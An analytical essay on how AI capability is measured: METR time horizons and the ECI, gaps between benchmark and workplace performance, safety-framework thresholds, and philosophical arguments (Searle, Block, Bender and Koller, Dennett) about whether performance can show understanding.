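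Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal amounts of progress. The horizon may have grown tenfold in a year, but concluding that models improved as much as they did during the last tenfold increase requires checking that difficulty rose equally over both ranges of task length. The same problem may recur among longer tasks. If week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for models than two-day tasks, horizons will rise quickly with little improvement in the models. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, steady progress will look like a stall.

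Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's plot, the estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's numbers may therefore be better as scores for software ability than as literal lengths of time.

Any scale of this kind depends on several assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether human time predicts how hard a task is for a model, and whether equal ratios of time mean equal differences in difficulty. They assumed, without testing, that the tasks represent real work, that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, and that human time means the same thing from task to task. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of whether models will succeed, as METR found when it tried the method on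 questions about videos.

### Whether ability comes in equal steps

Saying that models are improving faster than before requires a scale on which each one-unit gain is the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 1°C to 2°C is as much warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

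The size of the ECI's steps depends on the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, rising from 88% to 98% is a gain of 1.9 units, almost as much as rising from 50% to 88%. If ability instead rose in proportion to the score, the gain from 88% to 98% would be only about a quarter of the gain from 50% to 88%. We can't tell from the scores which is right. Lewis cites a comparison by Epoch AI in which a logistic curve and a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation.

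Lewis considers that a fairly minor problem, because the broad picture looks much the same with either curve. He worries more that the tests change along with the models. By his rough calculation, the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Models that reason at length before answering appeared at about the same time. The ECI rises faster from mid-2024, which could mean that progress sped up or that test makers began testing what the new models were best at.

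Growth in time horizons also speeds up in 2024. But METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and Lewis notes that the speedup comes roughly where models finish the short ones. The same kind of distortion could affect both measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would fit the same data.

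He also shows how much the apparent shape of progress depends on what the vertical axis measures. On METR's tasks, a model's horizon doubles roughly once for each additional 6 percentage points of the tasks it solves. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon in hours follows an exponential curve, while the share of tasks solved rises in a fairly straight line, by about 17 percentage points a year.

Treating time horizons as amounts of ability leads to strange conclusions. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so on that reading one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired professionals at maintenance tasks from METR's code, so a task that takes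 a contractor two hours might take someone who knows the code 12 minutes.

A fair defence of reporting horizons in hours is that hours of work matter in themselves, whether or not they measure ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth much more to them. But this doesn't justify saying that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable, or even twice as useful, since its usefulness also depends on how often it fails and how long people spend checking its work.

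Claims about acceleration are the most vulnerable to Lewis's argument. In November 2026, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes this as twofold progress on the ECI. If the same improvement adds more ECI points at the top of the scale, steady progress could produce the same result. Refitting the index with other curves and a fixed set of benchmarks would help check this. METR also had evidence from inside the company, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well that evidence makes up for the scale's weakness.

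### Which claims hold up

Kwa, a main developer of METR's method, thinks many people overstate its precision. In a January note for METR (2026), he used Opus 4.5 as an example. METR then estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in caring whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

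He stands by the growth over several years, and the numbers support him. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Going from there to 27 hours is a 400-fold increase in 44 months, or a doubling about every five months. If the true first figure is twice as high and the true last figure is half as high, the increase is still 100-fold, with a doubling every six or seven months. Errors of that size would ruin a comparison between two models released in the same spring, but they are too small to explain this growth.

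The order of two models is also less sensitive to the choice of tasks than the ratio between their scores. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5 on all of METR's tasks. On the private tasks alone, the ratio is about 1.5 if Opus 4.5's horizon stays near 293 minutes, as most models' did, but Opus 4.6 is ahead either way. Similarly, a lead on the ECI means little if it depends on one set of benchmarks or one curve. A report that a model solved half of a set of eight-hour tasks doesn't depend on the scale.

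A 50% horizon is a poor guide to which jobs a firm can hand over to a model. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench show how hard it would be to keep faulty tasks that rare.

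A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November report added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are many times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies.

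## Checking whether scores predict results outside the test

People who run performance tests usually defend them on practical grounds, expecting a model with higher scores to do more useful work, whatever goes on inside it. Researchers can check that forecast. A score's predictive validity is the degree to which it forecasts results outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl's test X, for example, had some predictive validity for sweaty palms, whether or not it measured anxiety.

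A researcher can record the scores of several models, wait for the results they should predict, and measure how closely the two agree. It is better to compare models that people use for the same work at the same time, because a shared rise in scores and results over a year isn't enough to show that one predicts the other. Scores, spending on AI and the number of people using it all rose during 2026, and any two rising quantities correlate.

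METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in participants' skill explain the gap. But a script's running time is as easy to score as a benchmark, so the pilot provides little evidence about less clearly defined work.

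METR proposed time horizons partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear" (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, which seem easier to interpret. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the resulting graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Records of what agents achieve at work are a better test of that claim than the graph is.

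### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has such records for the company's own researchers. It estimates how often coding agents finish a task without human help. The table shows the rates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
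|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team that mostly writes such code would learn little from the 46%.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If the only tasks were monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25%), moving a fifth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 0.2 × (79 − 25), or about 11 points, even if the agents hadn't improved. More than two-fifths of the tasks would have to move to produce the whole 23-point rise, so better agents probably explain some of it.

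The success rates are also estimates. For a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If the omitted tasks were mostly messy ones that agents did badly, the rates were too high. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot and discard. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, so respondents could easily have overstated what they would give up. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

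### Why horizons at work are so much shorter

Naam compared horizons from tests with horizons at work, using OpenAI's data and similar data from Google, all at 80% success. For the same models, the test horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model on 1 September had a test horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a work horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

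Naam's comparison uses test horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores instead of horizons METR measured, which probably inflates the largest figure. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50% success. For one leading model of late 2025, METR's 80% horizon was about a seventh of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon would fall to about four hours at 80% success, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The extrapolation could therefore explain most of the difference between a 20-fold gap and a 133-fold one, unless the best model in September was far ahead of the public ones. It explains much less of the 33-fold gap.

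The standard of success also makes a large difference, as a rough calculation from OpenAI's own figures shows. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, and assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, as they do on METR's curve. In October the log-odds were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, a fall of 0.46. Extending that line back to shorter tasks, and doing the same for March, gives these horizons:

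| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam's figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI is plausible, since it is close to the 16 minutes. But at 50% success, METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times OpenAI's horizon.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The table supports this claim at 80% success, where the horizon at work hardly rose in seven months. At 50%, the horizon grew more slowly at work than on METR's tests, doubling about every five months compared with every 3.6 months, but the tests would still have been a fair guide to the direction of change and a rough guide to its pace.

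Two points are very little to base a line on, especially for the 80% horizons, which are far outside both bands. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for models. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, the success rate barely changes between those lengths, and the 80% horizon could be almost anywhere between them.

Naam's critics have also pointed out that some tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of the tasks researchers ask for were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a fifth were impossible, it would have to succeed at all the rest.

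That leaves a roughly 12-fold gap at 50% success, and messy work is one likely cause. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

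An hour may also represent much more work on OpenAI's scale than on METR's. METR's human times come from people new to the project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows it. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than newcomers. A difference that large could account for most of a 12-fold gap, though it comes from one set of maintenance tasks and may be unusual. Ordinary error in METR's human times would not explain a gap that size, since ErnestScribbler puts its effect at a factor of 2.3.

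OpenAI's figures also count only tasks that agents finished without help. METR's models get no help either, but they get complete instructions, whereas a researcher may write one line and expect to correct the agent later. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, so including them more than doubles the success rate for tasks of that length.

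A firm can find out what work it can hand over to an agent by giving it 50 tasks the firm's staff finished last month, with the same brief instructions the staff had, and recording how often someone has to step in.

### More code than software

Even when a model helps people do more at work, their employer may not get more of what it wants. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows 802 developers at a firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The firm counted merged pull requests (accepted code changes). These rose 2.31 times per engineer, and the share later reversed did not rise. Developers produced more after they adopted AI, and still more as they used it longer, while the order seems to have added little. He and colleagues treat the effect of longer use as an association and rely on its direction more than its size.

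Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold while spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, so spending per developer rose more than 17-fold. Reviews also took roughly a tenth longer when developers had adopted AI. The number of pull requests is a weak measure of output, because a developer told to double it can split one change into two.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

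Much of the difference could come from the work that AI doesn't speed up. If coding takes a share f of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes coding s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

An increase of 180% means that s, the coding speed-up, is 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time, a figure chosen here to fit the 30% increase in releases, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56% more, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it, and get it approved.

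Review is an obvious bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations and found that reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. The code may have needed fewer corrections, or reviewers may have read it less carefully. If they were less careful, a steady rate of reversals is poor evidence that quality has held up, because people don't reverse changes whose faults they haven't noticed. People also reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

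Downloads depend on demand, and a tool that helps programmers write more apps doesn't give people more time to use them. The new apps may mostly compete with one another for the same users. A company could use a coding test to predict correctly that programmers will write far more code, and still be badly wrong to expect its sales to rise as much.

### Work that is hard to score

For its November report, METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year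 earlier.

The verdicts on the designs are compatible if a design can meet the standard without being worth using. In that case, the number of useful designs would have stayed at zero while the models improved. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that this can easily happen on tasks that are hard to verify, because a model may improve steadily for a long time before anyone working with it finds its output useful. A tester who records only "useful" or "not useful" will miss the improvement, then see what looks like a sudden jump. Graded ratings would help, though they depend more on the raters.

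LMCA, a dataset from the non-profit Redwood Research, tests how well a model judges the quality of arguments. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 texts that take a position on a subject such as decision theory or philosophy, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated the arguments, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs, so researchers don't have to settle the philosophical questions first. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5.

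The experts are a less secure answer key than a program that checks proofs. They gave 2,140 ratings in all, so at least 782 of the arguments have only one. If two experts' ratings correlate 0.5 with each other, and their errors are independent, even a model that knew the true quality of every argument would reach only

√0.5 ≈ 0.71

against a single expert. A score of 0.6 could then be very good. A tester has to know how closely experts agree before deciding that a model falls short.

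According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models are typically worse at tasks whose answers nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. One reason is that developers train models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding success. A program can check millions of attempts at coding or mathematics, but nobody can easily check a million proposals for what to research next. Testers also prefer answers that are easy to check, so benchmarks concentrate on the kind of work that training improves most. Progress on benchmarks is therefore likely to overstate progress on other tasks.

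Tests with checkable answers are still good evidence, but only about checkable work. METR's (2026) summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Adding tasks that need human judges would support broader conclusions, but would cost more and lead to more disagreement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

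### From a test result to a safeguard

Some developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take if a model becomes capable of certain dangerous things. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which can be applied without deciding whether a model is intelligent. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. A model would reach Critical in hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

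According to OpenAI's September report, preliminary evidence on 7 August 2026 suggested that its Astra model "may have" hacking abilities that met the Critical threshold. Without waiting for confirmation, the company restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall. The threshold therefore changed where researchers worked and which models they worked on, but barely reduced the total amount of computing.

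An invalid test can lead to the wrong precautions. Suppose the evidence comes from staged hacking puzzles with published solutions. A model that has memorised the solutions could trigger restrictions it doesn't need, which would delay the developer's research by some weeks. A model that is bad at the puzzles but good at moving through a real company's network could do much more damage, because it would score below the threshold and be sold without the safeguards.

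A saturated test leaves the developer without an upper bound on the model's ability. METR (2026) found this in June when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends, a little information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended task. The judgement may well be right, but it is a weaker basis for a decision than a hard test that the model has clearly failed.

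Outside evaluations don't always address the threshold, either. METR said in its September summary on Opus 5.5 that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the summary isn't proof that Anthropic complied.

What a developer should do after an inconclusive test depends on what each mistake would cost. A safeguard is worth having if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, H is the harm the safeguard would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguard. If H is 100 times C, the developer needs the safeguard unless p is below 1%. A difficult, valid test that the model fails could bring p that low, but a saturated one can't. The developer should then apply the safeguard, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A framework that requires safeguards only after a test has proved the capability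 would allow the developer to release the same model without them.

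## Deciding whether any performance could show understanding

A developer can choose safeguards, and a firm can decide which jobs to give an agent, without asking whether the model understands its work. Many people still take high scores as a sign that it does. Some philosophers and linguists answer that no score could show understanding, however hard the test. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of researchers working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

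### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

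Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. He follows the rules and passes back other symbols, and the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English. His argument is:

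1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. Searle does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program is not enough to understand Chinese, for him or for a computer.

Searle thought machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, though people often take his Chinese room argument to deny this. He thought understanding comes from the brain's physical and chemical powers. Some other material might have the same powers, but in his view nothing acquires them merely by running a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, whatever they are made of.

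The best-known response is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about hamburgers. Searle adds that the only reason to believe the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.

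Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence of understanding. But his example of memorising the rules doesn't rule out understanding, because something inside a person can have properties that the person lacks. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The imitated console may show only 16 colours while the laptop shows millions, so we can't infer the limits of one from the other. Similarly, we may not be able to infer from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the system he is running doesn't understand it.

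Searle's picture of a man looking things up in a book also misleads about scale. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that played the imitation game, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per number to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second would take about 26,000 years to produce that token. This doesn't refute Searle's argument, which doesn't depend on speed, but it is a reason to distrust confident hunches about what could or couldn't be happening in such a room.

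In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle says that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

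Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same gap as his answer to the systems reply, since the robot might understand Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. The two replies are stronger together. A robot that fetches a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese connects the word to the thing, even if the man doesn't. Searle would still deny that the robot understands, because it lacks the brain's causal powers. But he doesn't say which powers those are, so nobody can check a machine for them.

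### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line.

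Block's machine replies sensibly to anything, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. If both statements are true, sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces them also matters. Block doesn't require the system to work as people do, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but once we know where he gets them, they are no evidence of his intelligence.

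The table would have to be enormous. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The machine can manage with less, because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types 50 of the sentences, the table needs about

(10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰

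entries. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time and estimates 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn, which over 50 turns comes to about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. He also gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle. Even on Block's lower figures, the table would have more entries than that by the judge's 13th sentence, about a quarter of an hour into the conversation.

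Block knew that the table was absurdly large and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Actual models do not hold open conversations by looking up stored replies. LLaMa-3.1-405B did well in the imitation game, but at 16 bits per parameter it has room for only about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or one bit for every 150 of Block's possible *opening* sentences.

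Block also suggested that a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott answers that nobody has shown how to make the table much smaller without solving the hard problems of language and reasoning that the table was supposed to avoid.

The answers to a fixed benchmark are much easier to store than replies for open conversation. A test with 200 published questions needs a table of only 200 entries, which any model has room for. Stored answers could therefore explain a high score on an old public test. They are a poor explanation for a high score on newly written questions, and they cannot explain how a model solves an open problem. A model may also rely on shortcuts without having stored any answers.

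*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows its lack of intelligence, so there is no need to appeal to its inner processes. McDermott questions whether the machine lacks intelligence at all. If scientists one day wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into a table that gives the same replies, much as software engineers compute results in advance to save time. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott sees no way to rule out that the table has them too. Someone who agrees with Searle would deny that the original program had thoughts. Others may feel that any thinking happened while the table was being filled in, and that looking up the results afterwards is no more thinking than playing a recording is singing. Block needs only one clear case of sensible replies without intelligence,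 and McDermott has made this case less clear without showing that the table thinks.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make an argument about how a system learns. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

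The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases A and she urgently asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

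Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to work out i. Their argument is:

1. What people communicate is about things outside language, such as coconuts, bank accounts or imagined worlds.
2. Text alone does not contain enough information to learn how expressions relate to those things.
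3. A system trained only to predict text has nothing else to learn from.
4. Therefore such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Unlike Searle, they also predict that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". When they prompted GPT-2 with the message about the bear and the sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

The prediction has had mixed success. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that Bender and Koller also expected that a system trained on form alone could not learn arithmetic, and that small language models have since learned to add whole numbers. This failure shows that it is hard to tell in advance what a learner can extract from text, though a defender could say that arithmetic is an easy case because the rules for adding depend only on the digits. Guerzhoy compares the octopus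 to early astronomers, who couldn't touch or move the planets but still worked out how they travel by looking for the simplest theory that fitted the observations.

Bender and Koller also point to how children learn language, which is through shared attention with other people. They cite a finding that Dutch-speaking children who regularly watched German television did not learn German. This is good evidence about children, but a learner that reads far more words than any child hears may not need shared attention.

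### Does meaning need more than text?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though no such thing exists. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house for mailing very large packages, so the meaning of "postage stamp" can't be a list of the stamps they have seen. Piantadosi and Hill think it lies mostly in how the concept relates to others, for example that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model can learn many such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the motion of the moon.

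They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but they treat reference as one aspect of meaning that matters for some words and not for others. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and the octopus has some. They also say that a model's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another, so neither its training data nor its design can settle what meanings it has.

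Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a speaker must have any contact with what a word refers to. Suppose Luke reads one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would refer to nobody, because the ants, unlike Luke, don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Models learn from that community's texts, so their words may refer in the same way, though Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved it. Sceptics reply that Luke intends to use the name as others do. *The Outputs of Large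 Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model can't borrow a word's reference without such an intention.

Others hold that correct use is enough. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write. In Borchmann's view, a model that uses "justice" correctly has mastered its connections to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words, and whether this counts as human-like understanding is irrelevant. People use calculators without requiring them to understand what 1 + 2 means. But Mańczak also held that a few basic words can't be defined by other words without going in a circle, and Borchmann doesn't explain how a model would learn what those words mean.

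Bender and Koller answer that "use" has to mean what people do with language in the world, and that patterns in text are only a trace of that use. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even on some accounts that explain meaning by use, people learn language partly by linking "this is a cat" to what they see and then do.

Bender and Koller limit the octopus argument to systems that learn only by predicting text, so it leaves out many of today's systems. They agree that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations labelled by whether they succeeded. Developers now train many models on images and sound, and they train chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it also gets some feedback on the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens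 the argument's premise, but they note that most of the feedback reaches the model as more text, and changes the model permanently only if developers train it on the record. They know of no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what its words mean.

### Judging by behaviour

Turing replied to the surgeon Jefferson that nobody can check directly whether another person thinks. This supports accepting behaviour as evidence of understanding. If a machine says and does the same things as a person, anyone who denies that it understands needs a reason that wouldn't also apply to other people.

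Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He grants that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think it had a mind. But we would give up the idea if we learned that a program explained everything it did. We think dogs and apes have minds because of how they behave and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

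Background knowledge of this kind justifies treating people and machines differently, at least at first. When a medical student passes an exam, the examiners can infer a good deal about how she will treat patients, because they know how students learn and what earlier graduates went on to do. The same answers from a model trained on most of the internet are weaker evidence, though the gap can narrow as people learn more about how models get their answers and how well they perform in practice. Turing's argument succeeds against someone who demands proof of understanding only from machines, but it doesn't make the same exam result equally good evidence about a person and a machine.

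Turing claimed less for his test than people often suppose. In a 1952 radio discussion that McDermott quotes, he said that asking whether a machine could pass it was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes predicting what something will do by assuming that it has the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does.

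One objection is that this view attributes beliefs to very simple devices. John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle thought that this consequence was enough to refute any theory that had it. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. But a thermostat's "beliefs" concern only the temperature of one room, and we can predict its behaviour just as well from a wiring diagram, so we gain almost nothing by attributing beliefs to it. We could hardly predict a person's behaviour without doing so.

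Block's table is a harder case for Dennett, because treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies very well for an hour. He could reply that no such machine will ever exist. He could also accept that the table has beliefs, as McDermott's argument allows, but many people would find that as hard to believe as Searle found the claim that a thermostat has beliefs.

Dennett's standard is useful to a tester because a model can fail it. If a manager assumes that a model understands a lease, she should expect it to notice when two clauses conflict, to give the same answer when she rephrases a question, and to work out what changes if the tenant moves out early. If the model does all this across many leases, her assumption has helped her predict its behavior. The system Ellie Pavlick described, which is usually right but sometimes gives bizarre answers, would do badly by this standard, because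 assuming that it understands would not help anyone predict the bizarre answers.

### The wrong kind of evidence, or weak evidence

Searle objects that performance is the wrong kind of evidence for understanding. He grants from the start that the program answers perfectly, so a model that went from 60% to 100% on Humanity's Last Exam would be no closer to satisfying him. Higher scores would also fail to answer the argument that words need a speaker's intentions, if no behaviour could show that a model has such intentions.

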